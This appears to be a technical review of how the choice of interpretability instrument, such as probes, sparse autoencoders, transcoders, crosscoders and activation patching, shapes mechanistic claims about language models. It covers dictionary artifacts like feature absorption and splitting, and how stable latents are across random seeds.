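# Instrument dependence of mechanistic claims and how to test for it

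## What mechanistic claims say and which instruments produce them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the parameters, and nobody writes down what those parameters do. Researchers record the numbers inside a network while it runs, change some of them, and try to describe the computation in terms a person can follow. Their results are claims, for example that a language model represents a concept along a certain direction, or that a small group of components carries out a task.

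*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a human concept and look for parts that correspond to it. Both need an instrument, which here means a method together with all the choices that determine its output: architecture, loss function, random seed, training data, prompts, metric, and the values used in any intervention. Changing one of these can change the result even if the model stays the same.

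### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector. If h is the residual stream before a layer, then, in a simplified form of the equations that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give,

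h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, which move information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. Since every component adds its output to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the initial token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. An activation is any of these intermediate values, computed for a particular input.

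Single neurons are hard to use as units of study because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note the same problem with attention heads. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them. Researchers therefore mostly study directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates.

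The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. ("Feature" here means a property supposed to belong to the model itself.) Because the directions overlap, a readout of one feature also picks up others, but this interference does little harm if features are rarely active together.

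*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two features, f₁ and f₂, independently take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that keeps only the positive part of h recovers f₁ correctly except when both features are active and cancel. It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance in f₁, which is about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout explains exactly half, however rare the features are, because f₂ contributes as much variance to h as f₁ does. Two researchers who used these different readouts as probes would therefore disagree about whether f₁ is half readable or almost perfectly readable, even though both had measured correctly.

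Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that some representations are not single directions.

### The instruments

A probe is a classifier or regression that a researcher trains on activations to predict a labelled property. Training produces a predictor and its accuracy, along with a direction if the probe is linear. The researcher picks the property, so a probe cannot find a concept that nobody labelled.

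A dictionary is a set of directions, learned without labels, from which one can rebuild activations or a layer's outputs using only a few directions at a time. Each direction is called a latent. It helps to distinguish latents from features, as Shi and colleagues do, because whether a given latent matches a feature of the model is usually the question being investigated.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the basic dictionary. It takes an activation h from one place in the model and returns a list of latent activations z and a reconstruction ĥ:

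z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and there are usually many more of them than h has coordinates. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the latent activations times a constant λ, pushes most of them to zero. What researchers want to keep small is L0, the average number of latents active at once, but a count has zero slope almost everywhere and so gives training nothing to follow. Training normally also holds the columns of D at unit length. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every latent activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.

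Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs of this kind on small open language models, with D the transpose of E and no c. One latent activated mostly on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's". Calling it the model's apostrophe feature would be too broad, because it did not activate on every apostrophe and the same dictionary held other latents for endings such as "'ll" and "n't". Later work has catalogued related oddities, such as feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one does.

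A transcoder differs from an SAE in one respect, the target. It takes the input x of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output y:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

with the loss ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the motive: an SAE latent typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace how one latent affects another through an MLP. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an active latent to a later one is its activation times a fixed number that one can compute from the weights. Shi and colleagues add the necessary caution that this fixed number belongs to the transcoder, and describes the model only so far as the transcoder approximates the MLP. A per-layer transcoder writes to the output of one layer. A cross-layer transcoder writes to later layers as well.

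Crosscoders take in activations from several sources, such as several layers, or a base model and its fine-tuned version. They encode all the sources into one shared list of latents, and each latent has a separate output direction for each source. When the sources are two models, a latent can therefore contribute a lot to reconstructing one model's activations and almost nothing to reconstructing the other's.

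Patching and ablation change the model's computation instead of describing it. The researcher replaces the activations of some set of components S with other values a, lets the rest of the network run, and measures the change in a metric m, such as the gap in score between a right and a wrong answer:

effect of S = m(x) − m(x with S ← a)

In patching, the value a comes from a run on another input, while in ablation it is a fixed or averaged value. Suppose the prompt is "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and a second prompt has "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". We can copy one component's activation from the second run into the first and check whether the answer moves from "Bob" towards "Vanessa".

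Activation patching tests different things depending on the direction of copying. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. If a second pathway can do the same job, corrupting the first may change little even though restoring it alone would be enough to recover the behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method could also change the interpretability result.

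Researchers often combine instruments. For example, Cunningham and colleagues patched along SAE directions, so their results depended on both the dictionary and the patching set-up. Such work often produces a circuit, a subgraph of components or latents said to carry out a behaviour.

### Six kinds of claim

Papers use phrases like "the model represents X" for several different claims. The illustrative examples below all concern refusal, where a chat model declines a request.

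| Kind of claim | Example | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: information about X is present | These activations predict whether the model will refuse. | A probe of a stated type |
| Unit: X is a single unit | One direction stands for refusal. | Dictionaries, with evidence that other decompositions do not do as well |
| Location: X is located here | The model settles on refusal in its middle layers. | Patching or ablation at several places |
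| Causal role: X has this effect | Deleting this direction makes the model comply. | Patching, ablation, or steering (adding a multiple of the direction) |
| Algorithm: the model runs this procedure | The model detects a harmful topic, then checks for a harmless purpose, then decides. | A circuit that predicts the results of new interventions |
| Difference: model B has something model A lacks | The chat model has a refusal feature that its base model lacks. | A crosscoder, with separate checks on both models |

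Evidence for a claim in one row does not establish the claim in the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as an example. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, the information is present in that layer, but an earlier layer may encode another concept that influences both those activations and the refusal. Intervening on the layer addresses that concern, but does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that even when a component is important to behaviour, decodable and reversible under ablation, a claim about its semantic role still needs matched interventional tests.

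Location claims are easy to get wrong with a probe because whatever a transformer component adds to the residual stream stays in the sum until a later component cancels it. A probe may therefore succeed at layer 20 on information that the model wrote at layer 3 and never used again.

Unit claims face a deeper problem because any autoencoder's latents can change without changing its reconstruction. This happens when an invertible transformation mixes the latents and is undone just before the decoder. The sparsity penalty is meant to rule out such alternatives, but Joshi and colleagues argue that several sparse solutions can reach a similar loss, so a low loss does not establish that the latents are the model's own units. Barez and colleagues accordingly advise researchers to present SAE latents as one valid approximate decomposition. A single trained dictionary can suggest a unit claim but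 cannot establish it without further evidence.

Algorithm claims are the most demanding because they require faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the computation the model performs, not just its outputs. A replacement for part of a network can preserve its outputs without working the same way, just as a printed table of sums gives the same answers as a calculator by different means.

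The closest published scheme is a six-level scale from Shi and colleagues. It splits presence into two levels. The first requires the information to beat a baseline predictor, and the second requires a stated type of readout to recover it with a set accuracy. The scale also adds a level for replacements that preserve behaviour. It has no separate level for location or for differences between models, both of which matter a lot when instruments disagree.

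In a pilot on 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5% of 185 scored claims used wording that could suggest a stronger causal conclusion than the method supports. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted as overclaims. Language models did the annotation and agreed only moderately. The pilot also measured wording, so it does not estimate how many findings are wrong. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for stated assumptions. In ten hand-picked papers, they found no section setting out the conditions under which the causal claims would follow. They report the same for a further 30, but the smaller audit is more informative because the coders for the larger one read only titles and abstracts, which would rarely reveal such a section. Their underlying point, that an explanation can score well on a validation metric and still describe the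 wrong mechanism, does not depend on these counts.

### Model facts and instrument artifacts

A model fact is a claim, stated at a given level of detail, that holds under every suitable instrument that can test it. An instrument artifact is a result that comes from the instrument's assumptions or settings and is not true of the model.

Each qualification in the definition of a model fact excludes some instruments. "Able to test it" excludes those that could not have detected the difference. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Probes do not intervene, so a probe that finds nothing causal is not evidence against a causal claim. "Fit to do so" excludes a badly trained dictionary or a probe with too few examples. A researcher could misuse this second qualification to protect a favourite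 claim, by dismissing any instrument that gives a conflicting result as unfit. The definition is therefore only meaningful if people judge fitness on separate grounds, for instance by trying the instrument on a model where they already know the answer.

A claim can fail at a fine level of detail and hold at a coarser one. Suppose that refusal depends on a plane in activation space, and that one dictionary describes the plane with directions u and v while a second uses the same pair rotated by 30 degrees. Projecting an activation onto the plane gives the same vector in both cases, so any prediction based on that projection is also the same. The claim "this latent is the refusal feature" fails because the other dictionary has no such latent, but "this subspace carries refusal" still holds. Similarly, two probes trained on different datasets may find different directions that each capture only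 part of one larger subspace. Shi and colleagues review an empirical case in which days and months lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, and patching those subspaces changes the model's answers on two simple tasks.

Some disagreements go away once both sides state the claim and its level of detail, but others are harder to resolve. In a joint overview by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a harder case, about how language models add. One line of work presents evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, while circuits built from transcoders show something closer to a lookup table. Either picture could be an artifact, or both could hold at different levels of detail, and we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

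## How a dictionary's training objective shapes what it reports

When two instruments disagree, it helps to know what each would produce from data with a known structure. For sparse dictionaries, we can work out much of this without running experiments. The training objective combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Neither term refers to the model's own features, so a dictionary will match those features only where doing so also gives a low loss.

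Most of the effects below come from one inequality. Suppose two latents with unit-length directions d₁ and d₂ are active on an input, with activations z₁ and z₂. Together they contribute the vector z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ to the reconstruction and add z₁ + z₂ to the L1 penalty (the sum of the latent activations). A single latent pointing along z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ could contribute the same vector with an activation equal to the vector's length, which is less than z₁ + z₂ unless d₁ and d₂ coincide. Replacing the two latents with one for their combination therefore lowers the L1 penalty, provided the dictionary has a latent to spare. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends this argument to show that, with enough latents, an optimal dictionary can give every data point its own latent.

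### Absorption

Sometimes the saving needs no spare latent at all. Let a and b be orthogonal unit vectors, and suppose that x = a on 80% of inputs and x = a + b on the other 20%. Here b never occurs without a, just as the word "short" never occurs without the property "starts with S". (Ignore the bias terms, since otherwise the output bias could simply store a.) Two dictionaries of two latents each rebuild x perfectly:

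| Dictionary | Activations when x = a | Activations when x = a + b | Mean L0 | Mean L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: {a, b} | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Merged: {a, (a + b)/√2} | 1 and 0 | 0 and √2 | 1.0 | 0.8 + 0.2√2 ≈ 1.08 |

The merged dictionary has the lower loss, so training moves towards it. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce its activations because latent a can compute (a − b)·x, which is 1 on the first kind of input and 0 on the second. The resulting latent looks like "starts with S" but is inactive on "short", even though a is present there.

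Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that training can reach it by small steps. They let the encoder direction for a become a − δb and the other latent's direction become b + δa, with δ running from 0 (separate) to 1 (merged). Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, while the L1 penalty on inputs containing both features is 2 − δ. Their proof does not fix the directions at unit length, so in the example above full absorption would have a mean L1 of 1.0 instead of 1.08. With unit-length directions, the penalty on inputs containing both features is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also decreases throughout, from 2 to √2.

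The argument depends on b implying a. If b also occurred alone, the merged dictionary would have to build it by subtracting a from a + b, which is impossible because activations cannot be negative. Chanin and colleagues checked this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but merged two of them when one implied the other. When the implication held only 95% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever the specific feature was present.

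The "short" example comes from an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detected words starting with S fairly well but was inactive on "short". A latent for "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's similarity, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Ablating this latent had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the word's first letter, and that effect disappeared once the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent. So the model did represent and use the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the dictionary's general latent for S missed it.

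They then measured how often this happens across hundreds of SAEs. Their absorption rate counts a word if a probe classifies it correctly, the general latents are all inactive on it, and ablation singles out one other latent aligned with the probe. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The rate depends on thresholds they chose by inspection. They think it is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

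### Splitting with width

When a dictionary has spare latents, the inequality applies even to independent features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs one. If colours and shapes have orthogonal directions of equal strength, the L1 penalty per object falls from 2 to √2. The larger dictionary has no latent for "blue", although blue is one of the six properties that generated the data.

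In feature splitting, several specific latents in a wider dictionary replace a broad latent in a narrower one. In a well-known case, a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Splitting can be harmless, as when Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with upper-case and lower-case L, which a reader can easily recombine. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent is still there, with a few unexplained gaps in when it activates.

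Leask and colleagues asked whether any width gives a canonical dictionary, meaning one whose units are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler units). Lin and Liu count atomicity among the unstated assumptions of SAE papers. Leask and colleagues first tested completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method called stitching. An inserted latent that lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates something already there.

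They did this with eight SAEs, from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Adding a latent tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error if the latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in that SAE, so the researchers used 0.7 as the threshold. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents (about 43%) in the second-smallest SAE were new relative to the smallest. Adding them all cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them was active on "make sure", for which the smaller SAE had no similar latent. The count depends on the threshold, and the suitable value for Gemma 2 2B was 0.4. But the fall in error does not depend on any label, so small dictionaries do seem to be incomplete.

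The second experiment tested whether latents are atomic. The researchers trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, to rebuild the 49,152 latent directions of a large SAE from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents. On average, about four meta-latents were active per latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check the breakdowns, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

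This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs are combinations, but weaker evidence of what they combine. The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions, and it is also a sparse dictionary, subject to the same pressures as the SAE it decomposes. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found irreducible units and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise choosing the SAE's width to suit the task.

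### Features with more than one dimension

Each feature so far has had a single direction, but suppose a feature takes values spread evenly around a circle, as a time of day might. Four latents pointing east, north, west and south can rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at once and a mean L1 of 4/π, or about 1.27. Rotating all four by any angle gives the same reconstruction and the same mean L1. Infinitely many sets of latents therefore satisfy the objective equally well, and which one training produces depends on accidents such as the initial parameters. As with the refusal plane in the previous section, only claims about the whole plane hold for all of them.

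The number of latents is just as arbitrary. If the encoder could choose activations freely, n evenly spaced latents would reconstruct each point from its two nearest directions at a mean L1 of tan(π/n)/(π/n). That is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24, so each added latent lowers the L1, but by less each time. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ordinary ReLU SAEs on a circle and saw the same pattern, with latents "tiling" the circle in ever shorter arcs. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. If the circle holds just seven points, like the days of the week, a wide enough dictionary can give each day its own latent, and someone who inspects the latents one by one will find seven concepts and no cycle. The helix of numbers mentioned earlier could be split into separate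 latents in the same way.

Tiling also uses up latents that could have represented rarer features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents on data with one very common curved feature and many simple ones, and found that it recovered only about 3 million features. They could not determine whether real SAEs behave like this. In their other experiments, the SAEs stopped tiling early when points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. Real features may well vary in both ways.

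### When the permitted number of active latents is wrong

The reconstruction term also distorts dictionaries. Suppose an input contains eleven features but the dictionary may use only five latents, leaving six features unrepresented. If each active latent's direction leans slightly towards the features that usually accompany it, the reconstruction will on average recover some of what is missing. A dictionary with these impure latents therefore has a lower reconstruction error than one with correct latents.

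Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed on artificial data that the training objective can favour latents that mix features over latents that match them. The data had 50 orthogonal features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, but the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features under the same limit. Poor optimisation does not explain the mixing, because it also appeared in a smaller experiment where training started from the correct dictionary and L0 was set to 1.8 instead of the true 2. Latents gained a positive component of features that tended to occur with their own, and a negative component of features that tended not to. In the 50-feature experiment, an SAE with an L0 of 18, which is too high, also mixed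 features but kept many correct latents.

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. On this artificial data, they would reject the correct dictionary. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated features, and they attribute this to the reconstruction loss, not to sparsity.

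Nobody knows the true L0 for real models, or whether one exists. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check based on the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions, which should rise when latents share mixed-in components. On the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and detection of labelled concepts from a few latents also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The check is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one, because the similarity can be nearly constant over a wide range of L0.

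An L0 of 200 may not be right even for Gemma 2 2B. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues had found the cleanest latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the model's earlier layers and 50 to 100 in later ones, although the SAEs and tasks were different and they warned against reading an optimum into their plots. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

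### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

Dorrell explains several of these effects with one condition, which a dictionary must meet if no small change can improve it. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty, unit-length directions and an encoder free to choose any non-negative activations.

For two latents, let θ be the angle between their directions, z₂ the activation of latent 2, and m the mean of z₂ over the data, and suppose that z₂ is sometimes zero. The condition is that −cos θ lies between the smallest and largest values of z₂/m − 1 on inputs where latent 1 is inactive, and that the same holds with the latents exchanged. For a whole dictionary, the values of −cos θ between one latent and all the others form a vector, which must lie in the convex hull of the corresponding points (the smallest convex region that contains them).

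Let latent 1 stand for "dog" and latent 2 for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so z₂/m − 1 is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain distinct latents for a category and its subcategory, even if the model represents both. Absorption restores the condition by turning "dog" into "dog other than a labrador", and splitting restores it by replacing "dog" with a set of breeds.

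The same approach accounts for other oddities:

- **Opposite pairs.** SAEs sometimes contain two frequently active latents that point in opposite directions. Dorrell shows that in one dimension, with a weak penalty, a quantity that is active more than half the time gets two such latents, and one that is active less often gets a single latent. Earlier work had found that the pairs disappear when latents may take negative values.
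- **Missing features.** A feature that varies widely while each latent is inactive can remain in the reconstruction error at an optimum, so the lack of a latent for it does not show that the model lacks the feature.
- **Contaminated directions.** If a dictionary has a "dog" latent and none for labradors, an optimal "dog" direction has to include some of the labrador direction, even when the two are orthogonal in the model.

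Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with web text. There were no violations among the 3,700 sufficiently active latents (about 14 million pairs), and none when the text came from English Wikipedia. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. They also appeared when the SAE was applied to other layers, and became more numerous with distance from layer 8. In one case, a latent that responded to French loan words in English text was active across much of French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active, which created the kind of hierarchy that an optimal dictionary excludes.

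This gives researchers an easy way to detect that a dictionary does not suit the data they are applying it to. Passing the test is less informative, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, Dorrell checked it mainly on pairs, and it concerns the fit between the dictionary and the objective. A dictionary that passes has no parent-child pairs of latents because the objective rules them out, so their absence does not show whether the model has parent-child features.

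### Whether a lost general latent comes back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more optimistic theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic features, and prove that, under further conditions on the data, dictionaries with a suitable L0 recover more of these features as width grows, starting with the most common. A testable consequence is that a general latent that splits at medium width should return at a larger width, alongside its specific latents.

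Peng and colleagues use a different objective from Dorrell's, which is why their results only seem to conflict. They fix the maximum number of active latents, k, and do not penalise activations below that limit. In the example with a and b, only the merged dictionary is exact when k = 1. When k = 2, both dictionaries are exact and the objective does not favour the merged one. If b is also sometimes stronger than a, the merged latent contributes too much of a on those inputs and no latent can subtract the excess, so the objective favours the separate dictionary. Whether a dictionary has a latent for the general concept can therefore depend on the form of the sparsity constraint, even when the model is unchanged.

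Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. That is compatible with the stitching result, since a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still add many new ones. Peng and colleagues also found general latents that disappeared and came back as the SAEs grew. The best latent for "starts with a" was active on 24% of the examples starting with "ab" in the SAE with 2,048 latents, and on 95% in the one with 131,072. The dip disappeared when they gave the narrower SAEs the same sparsity limit, k, as the widest, which suggests that too strict a limit had caused it.

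The practical test is to raise k first, then width, and see whether the general latent returns. If it does, the dictionary's settings caused its absence. If it does not, the result is ambiguous, because the dictionary may still be too narrow or k may still be wrong. The test still needs to be tried on the internal activations of language models, which this study did not examine.

### Observations that should first be suspected of coming from the objective

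Each observation below could reflect something in the model, but the training objective alone can also produce it. Good scores do not rule this out. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can do well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents.

| Observation | Possible cause in the objective | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A general latent is inactive on a few inputs where it should be active | Absorption | Probe for the general property on those inputs, then ablate the latents that are active instead |
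| A concept has a latent in a narrow dictionary but not in a wider one | Splitting | Raise L0, then width |
| A latent stands for a very specific combination | Composition to save activations | Try to rebuild its direction from a smaller dictionary's latents |
| Many latents with similar directions cover neighbouring values | Tiling of a curved feature | Study the subspace that they span together |
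| A latent includes a little of a concept that often, or almost never, occurs with its own | L0 too low, or too few latents | Retrain with a higher L0 or greater width |
| Two frequently active latents point in opposite directions | Non-negative activations | Treat them as one signed quantity |
| No latent matches a concept | The feature remains in the reconstruction error | Run a probe on the error |
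| Latents change their meaning on a new kind of text | Mismatch with the training data | Test Dorrell's condition on the new text |

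## What changes when only the seed, width or sparsity of a dictionary changes

As the circle example showed, training can produce any of several equally good dictionaries, depending on the starting parameters. The random seed sets those parameters, so researchers can test how much they matter by retraining a dictionary on the same model with a different seed. They can also change only its width (the number of latents) or its sparsity.

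### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent 12 in another, and researchers have to pair latents before comparing them. They usually do this by the cosine similarity of the decoder directions (the columns of D). Best-match pairing gives each latent in dictionary A the most similar latent in dictionary B, so several latents in A can share a partner. One-to-one pairing allows each latent at most one partner and uses the Hungarian algorithm to maximise the total similarity.

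A pair then counts as the same latent if its similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. This is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14. But it is still a loose standard, because 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and two latents that each match a third at 0.7 can have a similarity of only 0.49 with each other.

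Studies differ in what they count as a match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair latents one-to-one by their decoder directions and again by their encoder directions. They call a latent shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores the sign of the similarity, so two latents pointing in opposite directions also match.

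With more than two dictionaries, it is possible to score each latent separately. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, take one dictionary as an anchor, train N others with different seeds, and estimate the reappearance probability of latent i as

p̂ᵢ = (number of the N other dictionaries that contain a match for latent i) / N

The average of p̂ over all latents is the share of the anchor's latents that match in a typical other dictionary, so one can compare it with a shared fraction from two runs. Judging an individual latent requires a large N, because with only two retrainings, a latent with a true match probability of 0.8 will match in both 64% of the time and look perfectly stable.

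All of these measures compare directions, but matching directions do not guarantee that the same latents activate. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same input. In its experiments with SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 40 latents active at a time, the average similarity of paired directions was 0.81. The overlap between the sets of active latents (the number active in both, divided by the number active in either) was only 0.40, so roughly 23 of the 40 coincided.

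The latents that do recur seem to behave more consistently. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) studied the still smaller Pythia-70m and looked only at latents with a match in every other run. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

### How many latents recur

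In the best-known result, Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents were shared between two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found a mean reappearance probability of about 0.75. Most SAEs in these studies are TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latent activations on each input and set the rest to zero.

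| Study | Model and number of latents | What counts | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder match in one other run, averaged over 95 | About 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192, k = 64 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |
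| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192, k = 256 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 3% |

Several differences in design could explain the gap between 30% and 75%. Width is a likely factor, because Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as the number of latents grows, and the Llama dictionaries had eight times as many. The model probably matters too, since the overlap was much lower for Llama than for smaller models even with the same ratio of latents to activation size. The extra condition on encoder directions can only lower the figure, but perhaps only slightly, because encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated on Pythia.

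The other differences between the two studies explain little of the gap in overlap. Each group compared best-match with one-to-one pairing and got nearly the same result from both. Both groups also kept the training data in the same order across seeds, so their figures reflect only differences in the starting parameters. Paulo and Belrose studied MLP outputs and Gerasimov and colleagues studied the residual stream, but on GPT-2 the MLP latents overlapped more. Longer training raises the overlap, yet the Pythia-160M dictionaries were trained on 8 billion tokens and the GPT-2 ones on 1 billion. Separating the effects of width, model and matching rule would require varying all three in one experiment.

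An average also hides how unevenly latents recur. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the others, only about 1% would have been unmatched (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). In the GPT-2 dictionaries, 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and about 10% in at most 5% of them. More training does not eliminate these rarely recurring latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

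Sparsity has a large effect, and perhaps surprisingly, latents were less stable in less sparse dictionaries. On GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable latents from 62% to 50% and more than doubled the share of unstable ones. On Pythia-70m at k = 256, only 21% of latents were active often enough to analyse, and only about 16% of those were stable.

Choosing k by stability is risky. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggested that setting L0 too low makes latents impure, and that many public SAEs have this problem. A bias in the objective affects every seed in the same way, so a dictionary with too few active latents could learn the same impure latents each time. A latent that recurs across seeds may therefore still be an artifact of the objective, even though it is not an accident of initialisation.

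### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents can look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent was active. One latent, described as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something else. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would not have found the first latent.

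Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of stable or unstable latents to zero and measured how much this worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often, but removing the stable latents still did far more damage. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

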